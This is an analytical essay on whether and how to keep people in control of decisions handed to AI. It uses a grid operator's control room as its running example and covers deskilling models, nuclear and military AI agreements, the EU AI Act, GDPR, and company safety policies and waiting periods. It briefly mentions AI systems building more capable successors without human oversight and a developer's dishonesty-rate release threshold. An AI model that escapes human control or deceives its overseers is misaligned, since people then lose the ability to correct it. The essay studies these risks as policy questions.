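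People can't recover a skill they never learned. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people received AI advice that was almost always wrong. They suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time with it. They did better when they had a reason to be accurate, and the researchers who ran the experiment concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity to use it. That is good news about people who developed their judgement before AI arrived, but the paper focuses more on people who start their careers with it. If the advice is usually right, it makes sense for them to follow it every time, but then they never get the practice that would make them experts.

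The kind of knowledge an organisation loses also matters. Li distinguishes familiarity with a particular system, which any competent person can acquire given time, from judgement that exists only in dealings between people. An engineer's knowledge that one substation trips in wet weather is the first kind, and her successors could relearn it. Deciding with a city's hospitals and factories who should lose power first is closer to the second. A manual can't record the trust that makes such a decision acceptable, so rebuilding that trust may take longer than retraining the staff.

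Park and colleagues model recovery with an equation much like those that biologists use for fish:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work they hand to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, at a rate set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a rate set by β. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill, just as a fish population grows faster when it has more breeding fish. Because of the small number ε, usually 0.01, people can relearn slowly even if their capability falls to 0.

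Suppose people stop using AI for the task altogether, so that D is 0. By this equation, capability recovers even from zero, but reaching half of full capability takes about four times as long from zero as it does from a quarter.

Park and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect a society that has handed over a skill for a decade to need centuries to recover it. The number of years depends on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for a control room. The model also omits the possibility that an operator that had lost its engineers could hire some from another country, if any country still had them. Control therefore seems renewable, but a complete loss could still be economically irreversible for an operator that needs its grid to work during the recovery.

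### Is there a threshold?

If people lose control gradually, with no point at which recovery suddenly becomes harder, it is less clear why a fixed standard should replace ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In simulations by Park and colleagues, however, human skill drops sharply as AI improves. People keep most of their skill when AI is less than 80% as capable as an expert. They keep 59% of it when AI reaches 85%, only 16% at 90%, and almost none at 95%.

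They call this threshold a hypothesis. By their rough measure, based on test scores, AI passed 85% with GPT-4 in March 2023, and today's systems are far more capable. The losses reported since then are smaller and more disputed than a collapse would produce. Skills may take years to fade, or AI's test scores may be a poor guide to how much work people hand over to it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge of a subject and knowledge of the particular case. People gain both at once, so a doctor who works out how to treat a difficult patient also adds a little to medical knowledge. If she can get that advice from AI, she has less reason to work it out herself, and general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. As general knowledge shrinks, further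 effort becomes even less worthwhile. Once general knowledge falls below a certain level, it keeps declining until none is left.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and that including them would change its conclusions about stability. Generations do overlap in the control room, where older engineers teach younger ones. That overlap would end if an operator stopped hiring until everyone who could teach had left, which suggests that a safe minimum standard should protect it.

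An organisation can have a threshold even if each person's skill declines smoothly. Keeping two engineers on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays. An operator that shrinks from twelve engineers to eight can no longer cover every shift. A training college that needs thirty students a year to stay open also has a threshold. So the case for a minimum standard is probably stronger for staffing and training than for individual skill.

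### What keeping control costs

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the standard to be cheap. That is plausible for the grid operator, where paying the engineers might add 0.2% to customers' bills. But AI could bring gains in health and income far larger than the value of most resources he had in mind, so forgoing them could be expensive.

Colonoscopy gives a rough idea of the harm to patients if doctors do some of their work without AI to stay in practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic does one examination in ten without AI. In every 1,000 examinations, about eight patients would then have adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found with AI.

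An optimist can go further and accept the Polish result in full. Suppose using AI lowers doctors' adenoma detection rate by 6 percentage points when they work without it and raises it by 8.1 points when they work with it. The clinic then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. If the system is almost always available, the lost skill hardly affects the average patient.

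That is a good reason to use AI in colonoscopy, but it doesn't settle whether doctors should keep up their own skills. The standard is for the rare occasion when the system fails everywhere at once, which an average over ordinary days would miss. The drawbacks of keeping doctors in practice also look modest here. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more very small growths prevents deaths. A clinic could reduce the drawbacks further by running the AI silently and showing its findings only at the end, so that doctors looked for themselves first and then checked anything they had missed.

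The standard would mean giving up much more where AI does work that no person could do or check. If an AI system designed medicines by methods its users couldn't follow, requiring people to be able to do the same work without it would mean losing the medicines. The standard could still require people to test each drug and withdraw a harmful one, which would protect the more important part of control.

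### Deaths from delay

Conservation economists usually compared an irreversible loss with a financial cost. With AI, both sides of the choice may include irreversible losses. If a system could find a cure two years sooner without people approving each step, then requiring their approval would mean that patients the cure could have saved would die during those two years.

The choice then resembles the lottery game, in which saving the plant might achieve nothing. Many people might die because humans kept control, and humans might still be unable to stop an AI system when it mattered. That worst case includes both the deaths from delay and the disaster, so minimax loss favours handing over control. Minimax regret can still favour keeping control, but only if the deaths from delay are less than half as bad as the loss that control might prevent. Somebody would have to compare the two losses,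 and knowing that both are permanent doesn't help.

A government that sees deaths from delay mounting each year can end the delay, but one that has lost control of AI may be unable to correct that mistake or any later one. This is a reason to give control extra weight, but it doesn't justify an unlimited delay. Each patient's death is as final as any loss of control, and officials who presume in favour of waiting may extend a one-year delay to ten years.

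Whether a standard is tolerable depends largely on how it protects control. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, describes a temporary ban on AI that gives advice on individual cases, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In their model, this would rebuild general knowledge. In a hospital, it would also give doctors worse advice about some patients than they could have had, which optimists could fairly call intolerable.

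The Stone Center also notes that knowledge survives better in professions with mandatory training. Training and drills would let patients and electricity customers keep most of the benefits of AI. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted evidence that no other practice would meet the standard at a lower social cost. By that test, a government should try training and drills before it considers limiting how good AI may be.

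### Can one organisation protect it alone?

Many organisations draw on the same supply of skilled people, and each has some reason to let others maintain it. An employer that trains an engineer pays the whole cost and may lose her to a rival that trains nobody. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same problem with knowledge. A programmer who solves a rare problem benefits from the solution, but writing it up on a public forum mostly benefits strangers. They cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, one such forum, has fallen as programmers turn to AI.

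The evidence from the job market is mixed. *The Capability Transfer* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. AI was the leading reason employers gave for announced US job cuts for five months in a row up to July 2026, but total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025 and announced hiring was 37% higher. Employers may be moving people to other work faster than they are laying them off, which is good for the workers but doesn't keep anyone in practice at the old job.

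The grid operator is in a better position than most. Its drills mainly protect its own customers, so it gets most of the benefit, and it may have no competitor that could charge less by doing without a control room. But it needs colleges that teach engineers to run a grid by hand and manufacturers that make equipment with manual controls. If it were the only customer left, the courses and the equipment might disappear even if it looked after its own staff carefully.

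A software company or a bank faces more pressure to drop its human reserve, because a rival that does so can charge less. This is the competitive pressure behind the gradual disempowerment argument, so a voluntary standard would probably fail first where competition is strongest. A regulator could require every firm in an industry to keep a reserve, or have them all pay for a shared one. If ten banks jointly paid for a team that could approve loans without AI at any of them, they might not each need their own. But a flaw in an AI system that all ten used would affect them all on the same day, so the shared team would have to be large enough to take over at every bank at once.

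## Which AI rules already keep people in control by default, and what are their exceptions?

Governments and AI companies have already written rules that keep people in charge of certain decisions. The drafters wanted to prevent accidental wars, unfair treatment or dangerous AI models, and none of the rules came from conservation economics. But like a safe minimum standard, each rule protects something by default, and most allow exceptions, so it matters who may use an exception and what they have to show.

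### Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement in their accounts of the meeting, and neither named an exception, so it resembles Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1952 version of the safe minimum standard. An exception for when human control is too burdensome would be hard to defend, because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. The main drawback of keeping a person in charge is a few minutes' delay, though those minutes could matter if missiles were already on the way.

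The 2024 agreement is not a treaty, and it includes no inspections and no definition of human control. It also does not cover the information a president would use to make the decision. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Under the agreement, a government could give his job to an AI system as long as a person made the final decision, even if that person had only ten minutes to decide and no other source of information. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further, promising to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

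Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second might not.

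Neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it will work. Each president can therefore decide alone which actions are major, without having to show anything to anyone. Compliance would be difficult to check even if the agreement were written down, because a foreign observer who can count missiles still can't see whether a person or a program chose the target.

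### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components in the supply of electricity, so a European grid operator would probably have to follow the stricter rules. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

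These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It also presented the delay as part of a package to make European business more competitive.

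Article 14 has no general exception for cost, but the Act offers several other ways out:

- A supplier may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk after all, for example because it only prepares a decision that a person will make. The supplier has to document its reasons and show them to a regulator that asks.
- Two trained people must normally confirm a match by a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. A country's law can drop this requirement for police and border officials if it treats the requirement as disproportionate.
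- A national regulator can let a system into use before it has passed its checks, for exceptional reasons such as protecting lives. The permission lasts only for a limited time, while the supplier completes the checks.
- Systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes fall outside the Act. A government doesn't even need a formal finding like the one behind the Gulf drilling exemption.

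The temporary permission is the best designed of these exceptions, since a regulator grants it and it expires. The first is more worrying because the supplier decides whether its own product qualifies, and a system meant only to prepare decisions can end up making them in practice.

Article 14 also protects less than the standard for human control would. The grid operator might satisfy it with a few trained people who could overrule the AI system and shut it down safely. The Act does not require anyone to be able to run the grid afterwards, so the operator could comply and still let its engineers' skills fall into the critical zone.

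### Automated decisions about individuals

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has barred organisations from making a decision about someone by automated means alone if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing someone a loan usually counts as such a decision.

There are three exceptions. The organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and challenge the result. The organisation must show that an exception applies.

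None of these exceptions requires the cost of human decisions to be intolerable. The consent exception applies regardless of cost, and the contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. European data-protection authorities have read the word strictly, so a bank can't use the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed specifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

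An organisation might also try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 22 protects people one at a time, so it is a weak defence against a gradual loss of control. If a million customers each consent to automated lending because it is faster, each choice may be sensible, but the bank then needs far fewer loan officers. The right to human intervention helps a little, because the bank has to keep enough loan officers to hear complaints.

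### Company safety policies

Anthropic published the first AI company rules for handling dangerous models in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2024 version of its policy included an exception that said it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same level without them.

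Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's promises to delay depend on where its rivals stand.

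| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can |
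| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a careless competitor. That may be the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy commits it to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

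The burden of proof is also the reverse of the one in a safe minimum standard, under which doubt would favour delay. Anthropic has to delay only if there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

Anthropic must meet conditions before it uses its rivals' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. If it judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is a real procedure for an exception, but most of those who decide belong to the company that would gain from it.

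The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition sets a kind of minimum, but that minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards get worse.

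Critics have mostly objected to the loss of firm limits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has largely replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he prefers a company that admits this to one that quietly breaks its promises.

When the promises apply is already a practical question. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution to research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

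*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. A company can provide one by acting on the models it expects to have, as long as this changes what it does.

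### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use that model for research to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from building ever more capable successors without people understanding or intervening in the process.

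He also proposed a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first, a period that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The proposal is closer to a safe minimum standard than anything in the company policies, because the wait applies by default and nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that the company could end.

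Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model gives these median delays if the waiting periods stay in force as AI takes over more of the research:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
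|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main reason for the small effect is probably that the company's other research continues, so its researchers will have six more weeks of ideas to use when pretraining starts in January.

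Two or three days is little time to gain, but that count leaves out the security improvements Anthropic also wanted from the delay. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

### Is competition an intolerable cost?

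Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day one. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rival laboratories. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likewise thinks that Amodei won't wait longer without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. If they are right, competition works as an unwritten intolerable-cost exception to the waiting period, similar to the written one in the Anthropic and OpenAI policies.

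Bishop's exception concerned the cost to society, not a company's lost sales. If customers move to a rival with an equally good product, the company's shareholders lose and the rival's gain. A fall in one company's share price therefore can't show that society would find a longer wait intolerable.

Anthropic's policy makes a different argument, that a careful company's pause could leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In effect, the argument is that a company would achieve nothing by keeping the standard alone. A fisherman can make the same argument if he is willing to leave more fish in the lake but expects his neighbour to catch them.

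Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, put illustrative numbers on the choice to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then a careful company that stops alone lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%. But every company can consider itself the careful one. If two rivals both do, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong. The calculation also needs the kind of probability that the safe minimum standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

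Häggström would allow no exception. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So Lifland accepts competition as an exception too, but only after a serious search for an alternative. The American endangered-species committee normally requires such a search as well.

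Waiting may cost a company too much if it waits alone, but a tolerable amount if its competitors wait too. Suppose three companies could each wait 75 days if the others did the same, but a company that waited alone would lose its best customers. Each therefore waits only 14 days, although all three would prefer the longer wait. A law that bound all three would remove most of the cost that each gives as its reason for not waiting longer. When competition is the reason for an exception, a regulator should first ask whether a common rule would make the cost tolerable.

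An American law would still leave competition with China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up about 30% to more than 80% of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, which is longer than any American lead could last. On his view, a country that slowed down alone would face the same problem as a company that did.

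### Do these rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. Safety rules often take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while one with $10 million pays 50%. The large company might welcome such a rule because it keeps rivals out.

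Defenders can answer that the rules need not apply to everyone. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Amodei's waiting period would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a start-up could keep working with older models, and competitors would have some time to catch up with the leader. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably oppose both.

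This is a good reply on behalf of small companies, but a weaker one for a company about to reach the frontier. That company would pay the full cost of testing and outside evaluators just as it became a serious competitor, under rules that the leading companies had helped write and already partly followed. The government could reduce that cost by paying for some of the testing.

The objection also matters for human control. If a safety rule left only one supplier of the software that runs electricity grids, an operator that found a flaw in the software could not switch to another supplier.

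## Which method serves better for a decision to hand control to AI?

In the two-period example, the grid operator can close its control room now and save 10 in wages, or keep the engineers for another year and learn whether the AI system has a serious flaw. From next year, closure gains the operator 100 if the system is sound and costs it 150 if it has the flaw.

Under a safe minimum standard, the managers ask only whether giving up 10 is intolerable. It isn't for an operator that can still gain 100 next year, so they keep the engineers, whether the chance of a flaw is one in two or one in a million. If they computed a premium instead, their answer would depend on that chance and on the size of the loss.

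| Chance of a flaw | Loss if flawed | Premium | Advice from the premium | Advice from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 45 | Wait | Keep the engineers |
| 0.003 | 150 | 0.45 | Close now | Keep the engineers |
| 0.003 | 15,000 | 45 | Wait | Keep the engineers |

If the managers know that the chance is 0.003 and the loss is 150, the standard is wasteful. The operator gives up 10 in wages for information worth only 0.45, so it loses 9.55 on average.

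But suppose the 0.003 comes from a consultant, and the true chance is 0.3. An operator that trusts him will close the room and do 35 worse on average than if it had waited. Following the standard therefore leaves the operator 9.55 worse off if the consultant is right and 35 better off if he is wrong. Keeping the engineers is the better choice if there is more than about a 21% chance that he is wrong. Managers who can estimate that chance don't need the standard, because they can include it in the calculation, but the standard helps those who have no idea how far to trust him.

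Decision theory does not settle which method to use. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, compare expected value, minimax loss and minimax regret, and find no single best way to choose. In the grid example, minimax loss and minimax regret, which don't use probabilities, both favour waiting. Waiting has a worst result of 0 and a largest regret of 10, while closing now has a worst result of −140 and a largest regret of 140. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers economic models of climate change, warns that planning for the worst case is often too conservative. That matters less here because minimax regret also favours waiting.

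Dominitz and Manski also stress that the choice can change with the list of possible states. Suppose the managers add a state in which the AI system is sound, but an engineer wrongly overrides it during the year and causes a blackout that costs 250. In that state, waiting loses 150, even after the operator closes the room next year, whereas closing now gains 110. Both rules now favour closing. The standard has the same problem, because somebody must decide whether such a blackout counts as a cost of keeping the engineers.

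### What each method needs to know

The chance of a flaw is the hardest figure in the premium to estimate, and more years of records may not supply it. Suppose the grid has had 1,000 emergencies, and the engineers left the AI system alone in 950 of them and it coped. They stepped in during the other 50, so nobody knows what it would have done. Its failure rate without them could be anything from 0 to 5%, and another 1,000 emergencies would leave that range just as wide if the engineers stepped in equally often.

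Dominitz and Manski discuss missing data of this kind in surveys and medical trials. People can narrow the range only with a different kind of evidence or an assumption. The managers might assume that the system would have handled the 50 emergencies as well as the other 950, but the engineers presumably stepped in when things looked bad. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for firm conclusions that rest on assumptions lacking credibility.

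The standard needs less information, but somebody still has to guess where the critical zone begins. A cautious guess costs little in this case. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, keeping five more than necessary costs $750,000, or 0.025% of the $3 billion that customers pay.

### Which figures people can bend

A small change in an estimate can reverse a computed decision. If handing control to AI saves 10 in wages and a flaw would cause a loss of 150, a 10% chance of a flaw gives a premium of 15, which outweighs the savings, but a 5% chance gives only 7.5. Managers who want the savings need only argue for 5%, and nobody can prove them wrong. An auditor can check the wage bill, although the managers could still exaggerate the benefits the operator loses by keeping people.

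A fixed limit does not protect people if an interested party sets it too loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criterion for releasing a system, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The developer also allows for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing. Its example, releasing a model with dangerous cyber abilities only to trusted defenders, is sensible, but the developer itself decides when the benefits are large enough.

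### New evidence

A calculation can take account of evidence as it arrives. Suppose a serious flaw has an even chance of becoming apparent in any year that the AI system runs the grid. If the managers start with a 30% chance of a flaw, one trouble-free year lowers that chance to about 18% and a second to about 10%. If they repeat the two-period calculation each year, the premium falls from 22.5 to about 13 and then to about 7. The premium is then less than the 10 in wages, so they close the room after two good years.

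*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a more elaborate method, in which an organisation keeps adjusting how much authority it gives to AI recommendations by weighing their expected value against the risk and the cost of intervening. The paper also separates an AI system's reported confidence from the authority people give the system, which is a useful precaution against overconfident systems.

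Updating can mislead people if they misunderstand what the evidence shows. A system with a flaw that appears only after the engineers have gone would also have two good years, and the managers would become more confident for no good reason. The standard protects the operator from that mistake, but it would also require the operator to keep paying the engineers even after someone found a reliable way to test the system without them.

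### Many small transfers

Computed trade-offs often go wrong when people make them one at a time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that many AI developers now look at marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If a developer lets each new model be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

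The grid operator's managers could make the same mistake by comparing each staff cut with the previous year's level. A fixed minimum prevents this if the definition of "trained engineer" stays the same. A relative rule can also work if it allows no increase in risk. European transport regulation, for instance, requires new systems to pose no more risk than the existing state of the art.

An analyst could in principle evaluate the whole series of cuts in advance, but that would not be enough if the harm fell on other people. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models private decision-makers who put less weight than society does on people's future ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Even if they calculate their own interest correctly, they adopt more AI than is best for society, and the gap can widen if their choice takes people past a point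 where that ability collapses. A regulator could use a standard to stop them before that point, though it could also tax the use of AI. The paper accepts that moderate use can benefit everyone.

### Agreement between rivals

Two competing companies might put the chance of a flaw at 10% and 1%. If the flaw would cause a loss of 150, their premiums are 15 and 1.5, so if each would gain 10 by moving now, the first waits and the second moves. More discussion may not help if neither has good evidence. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns of this kind of gridlock under deep, or Knightian, uncertainty. It also warns of the opposite failure, in which people plan confidently for one future and get another.

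The companies could more easily agree to keep the same number of trained staff, each for its own reasons, and each could check that the other was doing so. The United States and China agreed that people should control nuclear weapons without having to settle the odds of a mistaken launch first. An exception for intolerable cost is harder to agree on, because each side knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them.

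Numbers can still be useful without an agreed probability. *The coordination gap* suggests robust decision making, which analysts already use for climate and disaster planning. They test each policy against many possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. Each company could add the futures it feared most, but it could also add wildly unlikely ones to block a policy it disliked.

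### Accountability

An inspector can visit the control room at night and count the engineers, but it is much harder to hold managers responsible for a bad probability estimate. If they put the chance of a disaster at 1% and one happens, they can say, perhaps correctly, that it was just an unlikely event.

A written calculation at least shows what the managers assumed, but a limit can hide the judgement behind it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that limits based on tests of an AI system's abilities can contain unstated decisions about how much risk is acceptable. It recommends that a wide range of people help set the limits.

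In American aviation, the federal regulator limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a safe flight and landing, to one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use their own limits and apply them in different ways. Having a regulator set the limits would probably improve accountability under either method.

### The case for calculating

The best argument for calculating is that waiting can also lead to deaths, and people can't judge whether those deaths are tolerable without knowing what waiting achieves. Bostrom starts with a very simple model, in which people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that AI far more capable than people could raise this to 1,400. Developing it then increases their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it raised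 the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

He then supposes that the danger falls as safety research progresses. If research goes very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research hardly reduces the danger, there is little point in waiting. The longest delays make sense somewhere between these extremes. A standard based only on whether people were still in control would treat all these cases alike.

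An average can be misleading, though. At a 96% risk, Bostrom's simple model gives an average of 56 years, which is more than 40, but there is only a 4% chance that anyone survives. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, objects to Bostrom considering only existing people and leaving future generations for later work. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. But Bostrom said that he left future people out, so critics can see the omission, and an analyst can add them to the calculation.

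### The case for a standard

The best argument for a standard is that people can follow it while still ignorant, usually at a known price. It may also pass an economist's cost-benefit test. Bishop and Scott recall Bishop's 1978 observation that the less preservation costs, the more likely its benefits are to exceed its costs. In the grid example, paying 10 to keep the engineers for another year is justified only if the chance of a flaw is above one in 15. If the engineers cost 1, the chance need only be above one in 150. The managers may not know the chance but still be fairly sure that it is above one in 150.

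Mistakes under the standard are also easier to correct, because an operator that keeps its control room for too long can close it later. Ziosi and colleagues say that benefit-cost analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. They do not recommend a replacement, and they say the usefulness of the alternatives for the most advanced AI is largely untested.

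This argument is much weaker if meeting the standard means giving up a lot, as it would if keeping people in control delayed a cure for a common disease.

### A minimum with calculations above it

The two methods can work together. Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues (2016), in *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making*, would let economists put money values on environmental damage only while ecosystems stay within biological limits. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. In its example, letting the agent act on its own gives a higher average reward but is too likely to break limits that an institution set in advance. Referring uncertain cases upwards gives a slightly lower average reward but stays within the limits, so the institution chooses that policy.

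If the grid operator's critical zone may begin at about fifteen engineers, the managers could set a minimum of eighteen and use ordinary calculations above it. Cutting the staff from forty to thirty would save $1.5 million a year. The managers could compare that saving with the cost of slower repairs and missed faults, using records from times when the control room was short-staffed. These estimates would be reasonably good because engineers would still be on shift.

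Safety regulators already use a more gradual version of the safe minimum standard. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the plant operator should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. The grid operator could likewise forbid cuts that leave fewer than eighteen engineers, allow cuts that leave more than thirty, and require a written justification for any in between. Counting engineers also avoids having to estimate one-in-a-million risks for a system with no record of working alone.

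### A calculation as a check on exceptions

Suppose the control room needs new equipment, and keeping it for another year would cost 60 instead of 10. The managers call this cost intolerable. If a failure would cost 150, closing now is better than waiting when the chance of a flaw is below 60/150, or 40%. If a failure would cost 15,000, the chance has to be below 0.4%.

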